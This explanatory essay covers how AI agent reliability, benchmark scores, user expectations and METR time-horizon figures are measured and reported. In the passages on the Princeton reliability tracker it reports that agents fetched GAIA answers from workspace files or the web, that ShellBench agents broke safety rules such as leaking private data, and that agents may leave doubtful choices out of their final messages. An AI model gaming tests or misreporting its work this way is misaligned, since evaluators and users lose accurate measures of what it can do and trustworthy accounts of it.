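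So agents "can choose a restaurant from conflicting records" 98% of the time by one standard and 26% by the other. Because the request asked for the files, leaving them out is a failure to follow instructions. Someone who only wanted a place to eat would probably be satisfied with 98% anyway, but an accountant who had asked which receipts supported a total would not.

In 4,560 attempts, the agent met every requirement for correct work but broke a safety requirement, such as keeping private information out of a reply. These were 11% of the attempts with correct work.

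Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded most of the tasks. It agreed with human graders on 89.9% of a sample of 278 individual requirements. A typical task has seven or eight requirements, and one wrong verdict can make the whole attempt count as a failure. Koc (2026) acknowledges in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that some of the variation between attempts may come from the grader. Random grading errors would make agents look less consistent than they are.

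The tasks are also probably harder than the average request. The designers checked their difficulty by running two strong models on them, and most tasks contain a deliberate complication, such as a phishing email or two accounts with similar names. The 62.5% is a reasonable guide to requests with complications like these, but it may be too low for simple requests.

### Has reliability improved more slowly than accuracy?

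Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied how reliability has changed over time. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and read files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service test for which Yao and colleagues devised pass^k. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

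They divide reliability into four parts, which they measure with twelve metrics:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether its accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
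- Safety is how rarely it breaks rules, such as charging the right amount, and how little harm results when it does.

The overall score averages the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide rare but disastrous errors.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but reliability improved only moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

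The team's measure of consistency may explain part of this result. Its formula, (2p − 1)², gives consistent failure the same score as consistent success. On the leaderboard of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, one with 50.3% accuracy scores 0.55, and one with 79.0% accuracy scores 0.87. Raising a model's accuracy from 16.7% to 79.0% would therefore make it far more useful but barely change this score.

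Rabanser and colleagues chose metrics that are independent of accuracy, which makes them more useful to engineers than to customers. When reliability is instead measured with something like pass^k, it can improve faster than accuracy. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, pass@1 on Humanity's First Exam rose by 8 points and family pass^4 rose by 24. Both results are correct, but a headline that reliability "lags behind" or "races ahead" would depend heavily on the choice of formula.

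Even the better agents succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others. The top agent on the leaderboard scores 0.83 for consistent outcomes, which with five runs per task means that about 18% to 27% of its tasks had mixed results. Where the model allowed it, these runs used the temperature setting that varies output least, so ordinary settings might produce more variation.

Many agents had more trouble with reworded instructions than with broken tools. The leading agent kept nearly all its accuracy when tools failed or data formats changed, but only 84% of it when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Customers don't phrase requests the way a tester does, and an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" should also handle "end my plan". A test with one fixed wording may therefore overstate typical performance.

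The team has since corrected two problems that make this project's older figures less reliable. The original formula gave a consistency score of zero to any task with mixed results, even four successes in five attempts, which now scores 0.36. Consistency scores from the first version are therefore too low. The team also found that agents could get the GAIA answers from a file in their workspace or from copies on the web. It blocked the routes it found, because an agent that looks up the answers hasn't shown that it can do the task.

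The newest models on Princeton's tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The tracker has no results for the GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable series, so it doesn't show whether the models now on sale follow the same trend.

### Success rates on real research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates for work that the company's staff gave to AI agents. It estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March.

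The average covers very different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce new models. But they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models for users. "AI agents can do research tasks" would be a poor summary of either result.

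These numbers come from tasks people needed done, which is an advantage over an invented test. But the researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and they may hold back tasks they expect an agent to fail, or assign harder ones as the agents improve. The rise from 23% to 46% could therefore understate or overstate how much the agents improved. A 46% success rate also doesn't show whether the agents would complete the same tasks on a second attempt.

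### When one success is enough

A model that rarely succeeds can still be useful if its answers are easy to check, as with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. This long-standing conjecture in algebra held that a polynomial map can be reversed by another polynomial map if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere.

By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Checking such an example means computing the map's Jacobian determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify, though brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. The counterexample would be valid even if Fable had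 failed a thousand times before finding it.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. It will need 50 attempts on average, but there is a 36% chance that the first 50 all fail. A 95% chance of at least one success requires 149 attempts.

The cost depends on checking as well as on the model. If each attempt costs a, each check costs v and the chance of success is p, the average cost of a solution is:

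(a + v) / p

At $1 per attempt and one cent per check, a solution costs about $50 if 2% of attempts succeed. If an expert has to spend $100 worth of time checking each answer, a solution costs about $5,050, and hiring the expert to solve the problem may be cheaper.

How easily a user can check results also affects which model is the better buy. On ShellBench, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 61.4% of attempts at an estimated $0.19 each, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 62.5% at $1.10. A user who can recognise a good result could make five attempts with Sol for less than the price of one with Astra.

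The checker also has to be very accurate when successes are rare. If a model succeeds on 2% of 1,000 attempts, a checker that accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones will accept 20 right answers and about 10 wrong ones, so about a third of the accepted answers will be wrong. If the model succeeds on 90% of the attempts, the same checker will accept 900 right answers and one wrong one. Software that checks formal proofs is accurate enough to use when successes are rare, but a tired human reviewer probably isn't.

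Some agents can estimate their own confidence, which might help users decide what to check. Rabanser and colleagues measured how often an agent was more confident about a task it had completed than about one it had failed. The agents on the tracker's leaderboard scored between 0.54 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance, and the most accurate agent had the lowest score. Its user could trust it on most tasks but would get almost no warning about which ones it had failed.

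If each failed attempt does harm, retrying makes things worse. A model that correctly refunds one customer in 50 leaves 49 wrong refunds or angry customers, and the one correct refund does not undo them. A person who approves each refund before the money moves can prevent this, but at a 2% success rate that person would do nearly all the work.

Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction between assistants, whose work a person reviews, and systems that act alone. They argue that an agent with 90% success and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. That seems right for refunds and database changes, but it would be too strict for tasks where errors do little harm, such as sorting photographs, which an agent with 90% success could do alone.

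By this reasoning, OpenAI's 25% could be more useful than its 79%. If engineers can test inference code automatically before using it, they can discard three bad attempts and keep the good one. But an agent that misses a fault in a training run may let an expensive computation continue for hours before anyone notices. Which result is more useful depends on how OpenAI's staff check the work, which a success rate alone doesn't show.

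### Tasks outside the test

Running the same tasks more often gives a more precise success rate for those tasks, but not for others. Suppose a model always succeeds at 60% of the jobs a company might give it and always fails at the rest. A tester who picks 100 of those jobs at random will usually measure a success rate between about 50% and 70%. Running each job a thousand times would not narrow that range, because each job gives the same result every time, so the tester would need to sample more jobs.

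Even this assumes that tasks are chosen at random. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that some models had failed, and Koc and colleagues had developers write tasks based on the most common types of request. Neither method gives the success rate for a particular hospital or accounting firm. An organization that wants that rate has to test the agent on a sample of its own work.

Small numbers of runs also can't rule out rare failures. If a model answers a question correctly six times out of six, its true failure rate could still be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A test of a few hundred tasks could not come close to showing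 that an AI agent is that reliable.

Errors also accumulate over longer jobs. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would finish a 20-step job only 67% of the time if it never noticed its mistakes. Real agents sometimes notice and correct them, so the true figure could be higher. But a model's score on the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam cannot be used to predict how well it will handle an afternoon's work, because single questions do not measure recovery from errors.

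The model may also change after the test. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions, but Google retired it and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they could not include the old model in their final results. A company that had measured the old model's reliability on its own work would have had to test the new one.

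## What users expect of AI systems and what they get

A person may expect too much of an AI system for at least three reasons. They may have read that it "can" do something and taken this to mean it usually does. They may have seen one impressive success and assumed it could do similar things. Or its answers may sound as though an expert wrote them. The cause matters because a more careful press release won't help someone misled by the confident tone of the answers.

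### Generalising from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one of a model's answers to others. Online participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from law and chemistry to puzzles about footballers swapping positions. They didn't name the model or make any claims about it, so the design separates how people generalise from how they respond to the wording of claims.

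People's estimates did not change for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. When people did generalise, their reasoning was sensible but sometimes wrong. After Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, correctly calculated an economic quantity, participants became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic question wrong. It also solved one of the football puzzles and failed another that was almost identical.

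Such mistakes can make a better model less useful. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. Someone who realises that the first model is good only for arithmetic will use it only for that, and always get correct answers. But someone who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects. If they ask it equal numbers of questions on each, a third of its answers will be wrong.

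To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched the answers. Let y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be a person's estimate of the chance that it will. Each question then scores:

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The weight α reflects how serious mistakes are. A value of 1 suits someone who will use the model whenever a correct answer seems more likely than not, and a value of 99 suits someone who needs to be 99% sure. The researchers then divided each model's average by the highest average it could have received.

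GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold, with 0.569, and was still ahead at 90%. At 99% it came last with 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse where mistakes are serious, because people become overconfident in those models.

That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions that a model got wrong. Judging by the figures, people would have given both models a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, with GPT-4's chance perhaps a point or two higher. Dividing by the highest possible score also removes GPT-4's advantage from making fewer mistakes. The estimates came from BERT, a small language model trained by the researchers to predict people's judgments, and covered 500 sampled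 pairs of questions. A gap of 0.013 could be due to chance, although GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama-2 model took the bottom three places. It is safer to conclude that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than those of a much weaker model.

### Answers that sound right

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how an answer's presentation affects people's confidence in it. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

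The researchers also measured each model's own confidence, which users normally can't see. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability that the model assigned to the option it chose. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

People generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the error was overconfidence. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better than the others at judging the accuracy of GPT-3.5's answers. In both groups, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of about 29 percentage points.

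The choice of questions probably explains some of this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and the models answered 50% to 63% of the selected questions correctly. Participants could not have known that the questions were unusually hard for the models.

A second result is harder to explain this way. When participants saw the models' normal explanations, they gave a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own confidence was higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. The models therefore produced useful information about which answers to doubt, but their explanations didn't convey it to users.

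In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People's confidence followed these phrases closely. Longer explanations also raised confidence, but they didn't help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. Different participants saw the same answer in different styles, and none of them read any claims about the model, so the design isolates the effect of how an answer is presented.

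To simulate a model whose phrases matched its confidence, the researchers then kept only the ratings for which the phrase happened to match, so that "I am not sure" appeared only when the model was unsure. In this subset, people's estimates were more accurate and better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, though still worse than the model's own. No participants used a model that always matched its phrases to its confidence, and people might rely on such phrases more once they learned that the phrases were informative.

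Knowing which answers to doubt did not help participants choose better ones. In the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model in 82% of responses. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that an answer may be wrong is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert.

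Single questions are also simpler than the work people now give to agents. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that traditional measures of confidence miss much of what matters in this work, because an agent must repeatedly decide whether to act, look for more evidence, check a result or ask for help. An agent may make a doubtful choice early in a long job without mentioning it in the final message, which is often all the user reads.

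### Developers who felt faster

People who use AI on their own work might judge it better than strangers rating trivia answers. The research group METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. When it was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

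| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Time for a task that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured effect | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The developers still believed that AI had saved them time after weeks of evidence that it hadn't, even though they had recorded the working times themselves. Nobody did the same task twice, so a developer who spent 71 minutes on a task with AI couldn't tell that it would have taken an hour without it.

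Developers could choose not to use AI even when it was allowed. If they had known when it would slow them down, they could have avoided most of the slowdown. The result therefore suggests that they misjudged individual tasks as well as the overall effect.

The experts' predictions were even less accurate, though they had read detailed information about the study and had an incentive to get it right. They may have generalised from earlier experiments. In one that Becker and colleagues cite, programmers using AI built a very basic web server 56% faster. That task is self-contained and probably resembles many examples in a model's training data, whereas the projects in METR's trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

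This trial doesn't isolate any of the three causes. The developers had probably read claims about AI tools, most had seen chatbots succeed at other tasks, and all of them read the models' fluent output during the study. Another possible cause is that waiting for an AI to write code feels easier than writing it, and people mistake less effort for less time.

The size of the slowdown is also uncertain. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, and 16 developers are a small sample. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the study that might have caused the slowdown and found evidence that five of them contributed, many of them specific to this setting. They warned that the result did not show that AI is unhelpful in other work or that later models would fail to speed up the same developers.

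### How the picture changed in 2026

The later models probably did speed them up. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) discusses a larger experiment that METR began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less among the 47 new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more).

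Neither result rules out zero effect, but both probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. The experiment therefore lacked many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to accept tasks they would dislike.

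METR now thinks that AI probably speeds these developers up, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. Anyone who still cites the 2025 trial as proof that AI slows programmers down is relying on a result that METR no longer considers current.

People can misjudge how much AI will help them and still have some idea of where it will help most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

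METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a newer pilot in which everyone had AI. Researchers randomly gave people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them all to make the same program run faster. After about 4.4 hours of active work, people with Fable 5 had matched what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. This is good evidence that the newer model helped more on that task, but it doesn't show how either compares with working without AI.

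### A faster task and a finished job

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, or spending 67% less time on a task. That is far more than the savings of 4% and 18% in METR's late-2025 experiment. But the difference is a poor measure of how much people exaggerate, because the tools had improved by the time of the survey, the respondents were different people, and the experiment's estimates were probably too low.

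Respondents gave lower figures when METR asked about the value of their work instead of its speed. The median answers to three versions of the value question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. AI may let a researcher build an interactive chart in minutes instead of days, but the chart may add little to the project, and the researcher might never have made it without AI.

METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both were overstating the gain. The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

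Even an accurate estimate for one task can mislead people about a whole job. In July 2026, METR used a standard economic formula to calculate a researcher's overall gain, U, from faster coding:

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time the researcher spent on coding before AI, g is how many times faster coding becomes, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work. Suppose a researcher spent half their time coding and now codes five times as fast. If code can't replace any other work (σ = 0), they become only 1.7 times as productive overall. If it can replace other work fairly easily (σ = 2), they become 3 times as productive.

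Company records suggest that checking code has become a bottleneck. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but software output didn't rise to match. With agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes similar data on 22,000 developers. Their individual gains persisted, but review times, bugs and incidents grew several times faster.

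A programmer who says "AI has doubled my speed" could therefore be right about writing code, while a manager who expects twice as many finished features will be disappointed. This fourth source of wrong expectations can arise even when the user has correctly judged the AI's performance on the task.

### The missing test of wording

None of these studies isolates the effect of how a capability claim is worded. Neither Vafa and colleagues nor Steyvers and colleagues gave participants such claims to read. METR's developers and survey respondents came with whatever beliefs they had formed from advertisements, colleagues and their own experience, and the researchers did not vary what they had read.

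METR's survey shows that the wording of a question can affect what people report. It asked respondents how long they would have needed to do equally valuable work without AI, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. These questions should have produced roughly equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably. If technical workers struggle to give consistent estimates of their own gains, readers may also find it hard to turn "can speed up your work" into a number.

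A survey that compared "can" with other wordings would isolate only the first cause. To separate all three, researchers could also vary whether participants watch the model succeed at something difficult and whether its answers come in a plain or a fluent style. It would also be useful to test whether the effect of a claim fades once people have used the model, since so many readers of AI claims are already users.

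High benchmark scores may also raise expectations that a model can't meet at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's own index of capabilities. A buyer who took "the most capable model" to mean "as good as an employee" would have been wrong about these tasks, though Hong didn't measure what buyers believe. A model that falls short of an employee's standard can still save the employee a lot of time.

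### Expecting too little

Some of the same habits can make people underestimate AI. BERT predicted from the judgments Vafa and colleagues collected that a wrong answer would change people's expectations about another question 46% of the time, compared with 32% for a correct answer. For example, people are unlikely to change their minds about whether a model can do complex chemistry when it gets a basic question about colour right, but are more likely to when it gets that question wrong.

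It is reasonable to assume that a person who fails at easy tasks will also fail at hard ones, since few chemists struggle with colours. This assumption works less well for current AI models, which can fail at simple visual tasks and still solve hard mathematical problems. Someone who watches a model miscount the coffee mugs in a picture may decide not to use it for algebra, even though it would have been excellent at it.

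Expressions of doubt can have a similar effect. Participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure", whether or not the answer was correct. On the trivia questions, the model's confidence was somewhat lower than its accuracy justified, so users would have trusted it too little even if it had reported that confidence accurately.

People who know about overestimates may also overcorrect. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in its survey. METR's researchers weakly favour the explanation that their colleagues knew about the 2025 trial and corrected for it, which would make their answers more accurate. But the researchers acknowledge that staff may have given the trial too much weight, or may do work in which AI helps less.

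## How press and policymakers read capability figures

METR, which ran the developer trials, also publishes one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was 4 hours 49 minutes, which means the model should succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person nearly five hours. A journalist who shortens this to "AI can do five hours of work" leaves out the success rate, and usually also the restriction to software and the margin of error.

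### How METR measures a time horizon

For most of 2026, METR used 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest take more than 20 hours. A program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

METR first pays people to do the tasks and times them. They are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two people means multiplying their times and taking the square root. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would make it two and a half. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid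 human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead.

The people METR hires have never seen the project before, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve on which the chance of success falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If h is the 50% time horizon, t is the human time for a task and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, the chance of success is:

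P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × log₂(h/t)))

When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance is 50%. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate, p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(ln 2 / b)

If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and b is 0.6 (an illustrative value), its 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours.

| Success rate | Length of task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 35% | 32 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
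| 65% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| 95% | 32 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

All these figures describe one model, so "can do 16-hour tasks" and "can do half-hour tasks" could both be true. The lower rows depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% but not at 99%, which would require many more tasks and almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in their instructions, no model could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

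A 50% success rate doesn't show whether the same tasks fail each time. In METR's tests, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would have helped with only about a third of these tasks.

### How precise the number is

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors, tried to correct several common misreadings of time-horizon figures. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

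Kwa also explained that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a person takes, not how long a model can work on its own. Models that succeed are usually much faster than people. The number also doesn't apply to all kinds of work. When METR used the same method on visual computer tasks, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

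Kwa warned that a 50% horizon of X hours does not mean people can delegate tasks shorter than X hours. Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because errors in them are serious and hard to spot. The illustrative model with the 16-hour horizon would reach 98% only on tasks of about 11 minutes.

In March 2026, Alexander Barry examined for METR how much its horizon estimates depend on choices in the analysis. Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest published horizon at the time, 11 hours 59 minutes. This fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when Barry left out the publicly available tasks, which make up roughly 15% of the total. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Nearly all the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks where the goal is to get the best possible result, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at. Barry suspects that the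 drop mainly shows how much a small number of tasks can affect the estimate.

In another check, Barry counted Opus 4.6 as passing every task under 15 minutes, including some very easy ones it had failed. Although this improved its record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve flatter. A flatter curve also falls more slowly over long tasks and crosses 50% later. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% one.

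The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest timings are therefore likely to be overestimates, since some of the people who tried those tasks may just have happened to be slow. Correcting for this could reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

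Barry's figures also imply an 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 of about 70 minutes, so a newspaper could have reported the same test of the same model as "12 hours" or "70 minutes". The choice of success rate changed the number tenfold, far more than any of the modelling choices Barry tried.

METR's other revisions show how much a single estimate can shift. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set, which raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, although neither model had changed. In early March, METR fixed a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) advised against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they would take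 people.

By then the models were approaching the limit of what METR could measure. When the longest horizon was 12 hours, Fox wrote in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, "We've just lost our yardstick." In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR has since added longer tasks. Its newest results are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to press accounts of the November update, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, have a horizon of about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

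### The case for the trend

METR's main defence is that the trend matters more than any single value. Kwa wrote that the most important results were the long-run growth rate, one doubling every six to seven months, and the year it implied for reaching a horizon of one working month, 2030.

The argument is sound but limited. If METR had doubled its estimate of every task's length, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the time between doublings would be unchanged. Horizons have also grown from seconds to many hours, so a twofold error at one point barely affects the slope.

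ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but individual horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

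Nguyen and Fithian also accept the exponential growth, and point out that it is a pattern in the data, not an assumption of the method. But they question whether every doubling represents the same amount of progress. When they fitted a more flexible relationship between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for AI, difficulty barely increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

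Kwa passed on a concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. If METR's guesses at how long those tasks take people were consistently too high or too low, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger engineers had attempted the harder tasks, which could also distort the lengths of long tasks more than short ones. The long-run trend is therefore better supported than the recent acceleration, which depends on the tasks whose estimated lengths are least reliable.

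### How the figure reached the news

Some of the wording that omits the success rate came from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced METR's original research, predicted that if the trend continued to the end of the decade, AI systems would be "capable of autonomously carrying out month-long projects". A reader would need to know METR's method to understand that these systems might fail half the time.

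News coverage in 2026 often took the same form. Coast FM published *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) in February, and MIT FutureTech published *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) in April. METR's November update led to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The openings of these four pieces can be compared with those of three more specialised accounts: Cotra's essay, Nguyen and Fithian's paper, and AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with David Rein, a co-author of the original paper.

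| Account | How the opening describes METR's result | Does the opening mention 50%, or half? |
|---|---|---|
| Coast FM | AI gets "twice as good" about every seven months | No |
| MIT FutureTech | Models can go from succeeding "almost never to almost always" in a few years | No |
| Newsroom America | Some capabilities keep improving exponentially | No, and nor does the rest of the article |
| Faisal | AI can now finish a week's worth of human work | No |
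| AXRP | Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes | Yes |
| Cotra | Opus 4.5 succeeds around half the time on five-hour software tasks | Yes |
| Nguyen and Fithian | The horizon is the length of task that an AI solves with 50% probability | Yes |

All three specialised accounts mention the 50% rate in their openings, but none of the four for general readers does. Seven accounts, not randomly chosen, are far too few to estimate how often the press omits the rate. That would require a count across a defined sample of newspapers, hearings, government papers and speeches, and nobody seems to have published such a count. Lack of space doesn't explain the omissions, though, since Cotra gave the rate in four words, "around half the time".

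"Twice as good" is the most misleading description, because doubling the horizon does not double the success rate. If the illustrative model's horizon rose from 16 to 32 hours, its success rate would rise from 50% to 65% on 16-hour tasks and from about 92% to 95% on one-hour tasks. Kwa also notes that doubling the horizon does not double how much work people can automate. A better model may need help half as often, but each remaining failure may be more complicated and take longer to fix.

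"Almost never to almost always" is more accurate than it sounds if it refers to one particular task. With the illustrative slope, a model's chance of completing a fixed task rises from 10% to 90% after the time horizon doubles a little over seven times. That would take about four years at seven months per doubling, or two and a half years at four months. The phrase would wrongly describe how current models perform on the longest tasks METR quotes for them.

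Newsroom America and Faisal both warn prominently about the kinds of task AI does less well, but not about how often it succeeds. METR's new tests include work that requires judgment. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Readers of either article will learn that AI is weaker at judgment than at coding, but may still assume that it usually succeeds at week-long coding tasks. If the week-long figure is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures have been, AI fails at about half of those tasks.

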